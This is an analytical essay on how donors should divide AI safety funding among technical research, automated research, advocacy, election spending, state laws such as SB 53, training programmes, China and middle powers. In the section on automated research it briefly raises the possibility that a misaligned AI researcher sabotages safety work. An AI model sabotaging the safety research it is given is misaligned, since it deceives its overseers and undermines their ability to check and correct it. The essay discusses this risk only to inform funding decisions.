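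In 2023 Christiano defended his work on human feedback against this objection. He argued that researchers needed to get basic methods working before they could study harder problems, such as training models on tasks that people can't judge. He thought the research had sped up AI only slightly, because simpler methods worked nearly as well for products at the time and companies would have adopted human feedback anyway. He added that holding it back could have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then face a more abrupt change. He didn't claim that all research on human feedback helps safety.

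Critics reply that human feedback helped make ChatGPT usable, and that ChatGPT's success drew money and talent into AI. Christiano's point that companies would have adopted the method anyway also reduces the credit his research deserves, since the research would then have only brought forward the safety benefits along with the commercial ones. His case is strongest where the early start let safety researchers begin on the harder problems.

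Charbel-Raphaël made the same objection to interpretability in 2023, warning that insights into how models work had already led to better designs and faster ways of running them. He later decided he had probably been wrong about the danger, because interpretability had not significantly boosted capabilities. On that evidence, the risk of advancing capabilities is a weak reason to cut interpretability funding.

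A safety method can also spread more easily if it makes models more capable. Arb Research describes one research agenda that looks for methods that do both. Companies will adopt such methods readily, but for the same reason they should be willing to pay for them. A large commercial benefit therefore makes a project less attractive to donors, even those who aren't worried about speeding up AI.

### Theory and unfashionable ideas

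Alignment theory is cheap because a theorist mostly needs a salary and time. Coefficient Giving's $160 million for Resolution and the British government's Alignment Project have weakened the claim that it is also neglected. That claim now applies better to small, unfashionable programmes than to theory as a whole.

The main argument for theory is that it might still help if present methods fail. Let $p$ be the chance that they do. Say that $10 million for theory has a 5% chance of producing a method that works in that case, while the same sum would raise present methods' chance of success by 1 percentage point. Theory is the better investment if

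$0.05 \times p > 0.01$

which means that $p$ must be above 20%. Somebody who puts it at 50% should value theory two and a half times as much as more work on present methods, and somebody who puts it at 10% should value theory half as much.

The 5% is the hardest number to defend, because it is justified only if theory relies on different assumptions from the methods it is meant to replace.

The researcher Richard Ngo objects to this way of judging research. In reply to Charbel-Raphaël, he wrote that big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. In a later discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially if they had considered only work that would prove useful within ten years. He fears that many safety researchers now aim for small improvements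 and no longer try to solve the problem.

Others in that discussion replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that scientific curiosity also drove the AI research behind the present danger. Another difficulty is that people remember Newton and forget the many curious researchers who found nothing. Ngo's argument is a good reason to fund some open-ended work, but it doesn't help a funder choose between two theorists, because it supports both equally.

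*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* suggests that even people who would rather improve models than stop to understand them should still hope that others do interpretability research. The same reasoning applies to unfashionable theory, but it justifies only a modest share of the budget.

Slow feedback is a serious problem for theorists. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that in the first six months the team learned little about whether they would be useful, because it had been measuring how well they reproduced a model's activity. Theorists, who don't have experiments to check their ideas against, could lose years this way. MIRI, which pioneered much of this theory, moved from technical research to policy and communications in 2024.

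Short timelines make the problem worse, but some conceptual work is quick. Charbel-Raphaël thinks working out what deception involves is more productive than looking for it inside models, and a few people could make progress on that question in months. So a funder with short timelines can still support theorists whose ideas might soon change an experiment or test.

### When AI does the research

Automated research could change both which subfields can use more money and what they would spend it on. In one early example, Anthropic uses an AI system to label features in sparse autoencoders. Labelling 30 million features by hand, at five minutes each, would take 1,250 years of full-time work and cost $375 million at a salary of $300,000 a year. Automation replaces most of that cost with spending on computing.

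The same could happen to whole projects. The table compares two invented ways of running a laboratory that has $10 million.

| | Mostly human | Mostly automated |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time per project | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Computing per project | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Number of projects | 83 | 143 |
| Computing's share of the budget | 17% | 86% |
| Share of results that are correct | 90% | 50% |
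| Correct results | 75 | 71 |

The automated laboratory finishes far more projects but produces slightly fewer correct results, and someone still has to identify them. If its accuracy rose to 70%, it would produce 100 correct results and be clearly better. The best split between salaries and computing therefore depends on how reliable the system is and how much it costs to check its results.

Tests of that reliability are still small. The August 2026 study by Chen Yueh-Han and others involved 28 human researchers but only ten target failures. A system that succeeded on eight of the ten could have a true success rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. Success on failures that people chose in advance also wouldn't prove that a system could notice a failure nobody had thought of, or decide which problem deserves attention.

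Some subfields are easier to automate than others. A computer can score many experiments in robustness, evaluations and training methods, so an automated system can try thousands of variations. A computer can also check a formal proof in alignment theory, but not whether the theorem is useful for understanding real AI systems. Computing budgets should therefore grow first where results are easy to check.

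Charbel-Raphaël worried in 2023 that automated interpretability could be harmful, and argued more generally that capabilities are easier to improve than safety because they are easier to measure. A misaligned automated researcher could also sabotage safety work. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called the situation "really complicated", but suggested that if researchers get the early stages right, they can be fairly confident that a system isn't sabotaging them, and perhaps even more confident in the next generation.

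For now, funders could reserve some money for computing instead of committing it all to long-term posts. They should be slower to cut experienced researchers, because automation increases the value of people who can choose good questions and recognise bad results.

### How three beliefs change the priorities

Well-informed funders can read all this evidence and still favour different research, because they disagree about how hard alignment is, when powerful AI will arrive and what companies will do without donors' money.

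The difficulty of AI safety matters because researchers design methods for different levels of it. Arb Research classes routine adjustment of models and monitoring of written reasoning as work for an average case, the search for concepts inside a model as work for a pessimistic case, and AI control and full reverse-engineering as work for the worst case.

The time available matters most for theory and reverse-engineering, which are worth funding only if the safety problem is hard and there are enough years to solve it. Companies' behaviour mostly affects how much donors should spend on training methods and robustness. Independent testing is useful in most combinations of these conditions, because even a company that does excellent safety work has a stake in the results.

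In the table, "soon" means within about five years. The last two columns show where a donor should move money within a fixed technical budget.

| Alignment | Powerful AI | Companies' unpaid safety work | More for | Less for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly easy | Soon | Extensive | Independent tests of companies' claims | Training methods, theory |
| Fairly easy | Soon | Limited | Robustness, training methods, monitoring of agents | Theory, reverse-engineering |
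| Fairly easy | Later | Extensive | Problems companies neglect, such as interactions between AI systems | Training methods |
| Fairly easy | Later | Limited | Public research on robustness and training methods | Reverse-engineering |
| Hard | Soon | Extensive | Independent tests for deception, research on control | Training methods, slow theory |
| Hard | Soon | Limited | Control, probes and other monitors that companies can adopt cheaply | Slow theory, reverse-engineering |
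| Hard | Later | Extensive | Theory, ambitious interpretability, unfashionable ideas | Training methods, short-term monitoring |
| Hard | Later | Limited | Theory and ambitious interpretability, with some work on training and control | Small refinements of existing tests |

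## Technical research against policy, advocacy and training

People who think policy work deserves a larger share of the money usually give two reasons. The first is that technical research lowers risk only if companies use the results. A company racing its rivals may skip a method for detecting deception, for example, unless a law or public pressure makes it act. The second is that researchers may not solve alignment before dangerous systems arrive.

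The two reasons support different kinds of policy work. Suppose researchers have a 20% chance of solving alignment in time, and companies would then have a 50% chance of adopting the solution, so the chance of both is 10%. Raising the chance of a solution by one percentage point adds 0.5 points to the chance of both, while raising the chance of adoption by one point adds only 0.2. People who are more pessimistic about alignment should therefore spend less on campaigns to get solutions adopted, because there will probably be no solution to adopt.

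Pessimists have a better reason to fund campaigns that slow AI development. If every extra year adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a solution, a two-year delay raises it from 10% to 20%. Some rules, such as a duty to report serious incidents, are useful whether or not researchers solve alignment.

### Dickens's search for neglected work

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, commissioned Michael Dickens to look across AI safety for neglected projects. His review, *AI Safety Landscape & Strategic Gaps*, came out in September 2025. To save time, he focused on two parts of the field where he thought he could find good projects, rather than surveying all of it: advocacy about existential risk from AI, and work to make advanced AI go well for animals. In the executive summary, Rethink Priorities describes the review as covering 34 areas and 77 organisations, but the 34 areas appear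 to be Dickens's project ideas, most of which belong to one of these two parts.

He ruled out technical research first. AI companies and philanthropists already spent much more on it than on policy, and several funders, including Open Philanthropy and Britain's AI Security Institute, had recently invited proposals for technical work. He thought those funders' staff were better placed than he was to spot neglected ideas.

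Dickens then chose advocacy over policy research. An estimate from LinkedIn profiles suggested there were three governance researchers for every governance advocate. He thinks further research probably has diminishing returns because researchers already have some idea of how to regulate AI, while very few people write bills or explain the danger to legislators. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 25% to 75%, so if scholars take 10 or 20 years to agree on the best policies, their advice may come too late.

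The evidence that advocacy is neglected is thin. Three researchers per advocate is the right ratio if research deserves three times the weight. The executive summary puts funding for turning safety ideas into policy at less than 10% of research funding, based on "quick estimates", but Dickens writes that he made no serious attempt to compare the two. He also didn't assess alignment projects, and doubted that he would have recommended any if he had. His review is therefore better evidence for favoring advocacy over policy research than over technical research.

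Two of his four favourite ideas are about policy. One is to talk to policymakers about existential risk. The other is to write legislation, because many politicians who would support a bill won't draft one themselves. Law firms can do most of the drafting, even if their lawyers know little about AI, so a donor can fund this work now instead of waiting years for new specialists.

The other two ideas are to persuade companies to train models to take animal welfare into account, and to find better plans for animals after transformative AI arrives. Dickens guesses that even an AI aligned with human values has a 20% chance of turning out badly for animals. According to the executive summary, work on animals gets less than 5% of AI safety resources. If value per dollar is proportional to the size of the problem divided by its funding, a dollar spent on this work does at least four times as much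 good as a dollar spent on AI safety in general. This calculation leaves out tractability, and Dickens calls his case "extremely basic".

Dickens considers the welfare of digital minds and the use of AI in coups more neglected than misalignment, but he set them aside because he saw almost no chance of solving them before transformative AI arrives. The leaders polled at the February 2026 summit, however, most wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power. Dickens says his decision deserved much more thought than he gave it. He spent three months on the whole review, gave some large topics about an hour, and had no background in policy.

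BlueDot Impact spoke to about 30 people, mainly in Britain, and reached a similar conclusion about advocacy in *AI safety needs more public-facing advocacy*, which covers think tanks, policy researchers and grassroots campaigners. Campaigners have an interest in saying the field needs more campaigning, so the agreement only modestly supports Dickens.

### What a delay would cost

Advocates often want rules that would slow AI development, and Dickens considers several objections to this. One is that AI could help prevent other catastrophes, such as a nuclear war. He replies that most people who study these dangers think the risk from AI is 10 to 100 times that of all the others combined. If AI poses a 10% risk this century and everything else adds 1%, a year's delay adds about 0.01 percentage points of risk from the other dangers. The delay is worthwhile on this count if it lowers the risk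 from AI by more than that.

Another objection is that AI could cure diseases, so people would die during the delay. Dickens thinks this matters little next to the value of future generations, but it matters more to someone who counts only people alive today. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths, about as many as would be expected from a 0.4-percentage-point rise in the chance of human extinction. To save lives overall, the delay would have to lower the risk from AI by more than 0.4 points, which is plausible if alignment researchers are making quick progress but doubtful otherwise.

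American rules might also slow careful companies and let reckless foreign ones catch up. Dickens thinks advocates can avoid this and sees the risk as a reason to prefer global agreements to national laws, but he doesn't argue the point at length.

### The case against a larger share

Dickens's biggest worry about advocacy is that it can backfire. He thinks past warnings about the power of AI encouraged some people to start AI companies and others to call for a race with China. To avoid this, he suggests saying that advanced AI is dangerous no matter who builds it. In the studies he reviewed, peaceful protests increased public support, and he infers that milder advocacy is unlikely to do harm. That inference goes well beyond those findings, because a legislator who decides that a cause is extreme or partisan may stop taking meetings about it. Dickens admits that he has no direct evidence,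 and that some people he respects think advocacy backfires by default.

Lobbying results are also hard to predict. Dickens cites *Lobbying and Policy Change*, a 2009 book on American lobbying, which found that most factors didn't predict whether an effort would succeed. One of the best predictors was the number of lobbyists who had worked in government, so a donor can expect staff with that experience to matter more than a larger advertising budget.

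Charity law limits how far donors can move money from research to politics. In the United States, charities may not support candidates, and a private foundation faces a tax penalty if it earmarks a grant for lobbying, though it can give general support to a charity that does some lobbying. Money already in a foundation or charitable account can pay for a study of a bill, but not for an election campaign. So even if a foundation believes political work is underfunded, it may have to leave much of the gap to individuals willing to give without a tax deduction.

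### The 2026 elections

Unlike most interpretability researchers, advocates also have opponents. In the 2026 US midterm elections, two networks of super PACs (political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections) fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards.

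| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $80M | $125M |
| Spending on the midterms | over $63M | at least $54M |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | about $15M for him | over $8.1M against him |
| Winners among candidates backed | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |

The sums raised come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The totals spent and the results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which uses Public First's own figure for its spending. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives the sums for Bores and cites an independent tracker that found only $79 million of spending by AI super PACs. The tracker covers only House and Senate seats, so it misses races such as the one for governor of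 Florida, but that explains only a small part of the gap between the two totals.

Anthropic, an AI company, gave half of Public First's $80 million, and everyone else gave about $40 million. On the other side, Leading the Future had $125 million and Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Together, that is almost five times what Public First's other donors gave. Without Anthropic, the advocates would have been badly outspent, and they can't count on its support for a law that would hurt its business.

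Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic also barred a nonprofit linked to Public First from spending Anthropic's gifts on elections. If the ban covered all $40 million of those gifts, Public First had only another $40 million for campaigns, less than the $63 million it says it spent. It may have raised more money later, or the ban may have covered only some of the gifts.

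Even so, $63 million is as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for all causes in its main 2026 round. Public First didn't exist when Leading the Future launched in August 2025, so Dickens's claim that advocacy is neglected needs updating if election spending counts as advocacy. His two policy ideas may still be neglected, because money spent on television advertisements doesn't pay for briefing committees or drafting bills.

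The election results don't show what the money achieved. Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, lost his primary even though his supporters at Public First spent nearly twice as much as his opponents at Leading the Future. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the two networks may have spent $23 million on a contest that made little difference to AI policy. Most of Leading the Future's general election spending went to safe seats, so its 41 wins are weak evidence that the spending worked.

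Events probably moved voters more than either network did. NDTV Profit describes a backlash against data centres and a series of AI-enabled hacks, and two thirds of voters said in an exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Any campaign for regulation in the autumn of 2026 would have looked successful, whether or not it changed any votes. Although donors can't control when such events happen, they can pay to have a draft bill ready.

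The industry's spending also backfired. After the attack on Bores, OpenAI's employees protested, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future. Safety advocates face the same risk, since a campaign that looks like an attempt to buy an election can create new opponents.

Equal budgets wouldn't give supporters and opponents of a law equal power, because blocking a law is easier than passing one. If a federal bill has a 70% chance of getting past each of the House, the Senate and the president, it has a 34% chance of becoming law. Opponents can cut that to 17% by halving the bill's chance at one stage, but to double it to 68%, supporters would have to raise the chance at all three stages to about 88%. State laws are a more realistic goal for a small budget.

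### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) shows how hard it is to credit a law to advocates. According to the California State Assembly, its sponsors were Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Encode was also one of the main organisers of a coalition of more than 20 groups that wrote to the governor in support, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, ten days after Dickens's review appeared. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025) called the signing the end of a multi-year campaign.

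The law makes the largest AI companies publish their safety protocols and report the most serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Legislators weakened it before it passed by cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removing contractors from the whistleblower protections, and letting companies keep their risk assessments of internally used models private. Anthropic supported the bill, and Meta called the law a positive step. These companies might have opposed a stronger version.

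The three sponsors of SB 53 share the credit for it with others. Governor Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then asked a group of experts for advice. Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* presents SB 53 as a way of putting that group's recommendations into law, and Encode AI (2025) welcomed amendments based on them. A governor is likely to sign a bill that follows his own experts' advice. If California had a 70% chance of passing a similar law without the three sponsors and a 90% chance with them, they deserve credit for 20 percentage points, or about a fifth of a law. Someone who thinks legislators would have dropped the issue after the 2024 veto without the sponsors would give them far more credit.

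Comparing states gives some further evidence. In 2026 Illinois passed SB 315, which, unlike California's law, requires companies to hire independent auditors to check whether they follow their own safety plans. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says that advocates of the earlier state laws had failed to get such a rule. New York's legislature had approved one, but according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*, it was dropped during months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence.

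Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. The nonprofit Secure AI backed the audit rule, and Rewind 93.5 reports that later amendments addressed concerns from Secure AI and Anthropic. Advocates had wanted audits before and got them when two leading companies agreed, which suggests that the companies' support mattered a great deal. But three states are too few to separate the effect of that support from other differences between the states, and the advocates may have helped persuade the companies.

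The debate in Illinois also supports the objection that rules need technical content. Industry groups argued that audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or standard safety rules. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. If he is right, earlier spending on evaluations helped make the law workable, but if the industry groups are right, auditors may check paperwork without learning whether a model is dangerous. Even a good auditor will only hold a company to its own plan, so a weak plan can pass. A campaign for audits can't achieve much more than that until researchers work out what a strong plan would contain.

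### Training people

Money spent now on field-building, such as training programmes, supports work that people will do later. It helps only if they start that work before the period when companies and governments make the choices that determine how dangerous AI will be.

In a hypothetical example, a training programme costs $60,000 per trainee, and 40% of its trainees fill safety posts that would otherwise have stayed empty. These hires need two years to become useful.

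| Start of the decisive period | Useful years per trainee | Training cost per useful year |
|---|---|---|
| In 2 years | 0 | No useful work in time |
| In 3 years | 0.4 | $150,000 |
| In 5 years | 1.2 | $50,000 |
| In 10 years | 3.2 | about $19,000 |

At five years, training adds $50,000 to the roughly $300,000 a year that a researcher costs to employ. That is worth paying in a field with plenty of money and too few people. Even the three-year total of $450,000 may be reasonable if no experienced researcher is available at any price. A programme that takes a student from first degree to doctorate is a much worse investment, because its trainees might need eight years.

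If AI safety has 40 posts a year and a programme already trains 100 people for them, training another 100 doubles the cost without adding a post. Employers may hire slightly better people because they have more candidates, but most of the extra trainees will end up elsewhere. Funding organisations that could employ them would then do more good than funding another course.

Placement figures can therefore mislead. A programme might report that 80% of its graduates work in AI safety, but if half of them would have found such work anyway, its contribution is 40% of graduates. If some of the others took posts that equally good candidates would have filled, its contribution is lower still. As with grants, a funder can follow up applicants who narrowly missed a place and ask employers how many suitable candidates they turned away.

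Supervision takes experienced researchers' time. Suppose one researcher spends a fifth of a year teaching four trainees. If the decisive period is three years away, the trainees provide 1.6 years of useful work between them. The arrangement breaks even if a year of a beginner's work is worth an eighth of a year of the supervisor's. That threshold is low, so supervision is usually worthwhile when trainees can find posts. It stops being worthwhile when one researcher takes on so many trainees that nobody learns much.

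In policy work, former officials seem to make the best lobbyists, so an advocacy group may do better to hire one than to train a graduate. Dickens also doubts the value of placing more AI experts in government, because he thinks officials' lack of will is a bigger obstacle to regulation than their lack of knowledge. He adds that governments looking for experts often hire people from AI companies, who may be reluctant to regulate their former employers. This is a stronger reason to screen candidates for conflicts of interest than to leave officials without technical advice, as the dispute over audits in Illinois showed.

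### Why so little money reaches China

A subfield can have enough money worldwide but almost none in an important country, so funders also have to divide the budget among countries. China, which ranks second in AI development, is the clearest case. In October 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, reported that independent AI safety work there has almost no money. Young people in Beijing told its writer that they would have liked to do such work full-time, but there were no careers in it outside a few posts and an underfunded PhD track. Training more people there wouldn't help much until somebody could employ them.

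A lack of rich people doesn't explain this. China has 539 billionaires with $2.2 trillion between them, and the United States has 989 with $8.4 trillion. American billionaires have about four times as much wealth in total, but American charities received about 27 times as much money as Chinese ones ($557 billion in 2023, against about $21 billion). Companies supplied 77% of Chinese donations, and most of the money went to established causes such as health and education.

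ChinaTalk blames two laws from 2016. The Charity Law puts charitable work under Communist Party leadership and steers donors towards state-approved causes. The Overseas NGO Law puts foreign nonprofits under the supervision of the security authorities and makes them register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner. One researcher found that many Chinese nonprofits got 80% to 90% of their funding from abroad before the law, and the same share from domestic sources a few years later.

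In China, the state does most of the safety work. Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed institute, has a dedicated safety programme and accounts for about a tenth of the papers in one database of Chinese research on the safety of advanced AI, though it also builds more capable models. China's counterpart to the national AI safety institutes is a network of people employed elsewhere and has no budget of its own. ChinaTalk considers some of this work very important, but points out that a young researcher in such a system has little chance to spend years on an idea that officials don't yet value.

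Independent safety work in China therefore gets too little funding by almost any standard, but a foreign donor can't fix this with a large grant. Dickens declined to recommend advocacy there, partly because the government might permanently blacklist an organisation. Foreign donors can more safely fund meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists, translations, and safety methods that anyone can download, none of which requires sending a grant into China. Chinese donors and companies could do much more, but only within causes that the state accepts, so their best option is probably technical research at universities.

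### A $10 million call for middle powers

AI safety work in countries other than the United States and China is easier to fund. In 2026 the Astralis Foundation, working with Macroscopic, invited proposals on how "middle powers" such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands could make AI safer. The call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, offers about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. If grants averaged $500,000, that would fund 20, or two for each of the ten countries the call lists as examples. The $10 million is about 0.5% of the $1.85 billion that funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* expected to give in 2026.

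The foundation accepts that an American or Chinese company will almost certainly build the most powerful systems first. It argues that other countries still have leverage because they supply parts of the chip industry, control access to large markets, and could act as neutral inspectors of any agreement between the great powers. Some have already used this leverage. The European Union adopted the first binding rules for companies developing the most advanced AI, and Britain created the first AI safety institute, which other countries copied.

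This is a reasonable way around a blocked Congress, because an American company that wants European customers has to follow European rules. Dickens likewise thinks advocacy has succeeded most in Britain, where companies want to keep doing business and other governments can copy the results. But this leverage is limited, because a company could release its best model in Europe a year late and use it at home in the meantime, and the most dangerous uses may be inside the company. Grants should achieve the most in countries that control something AI developers can't easily replace, such as the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print advanced chips.
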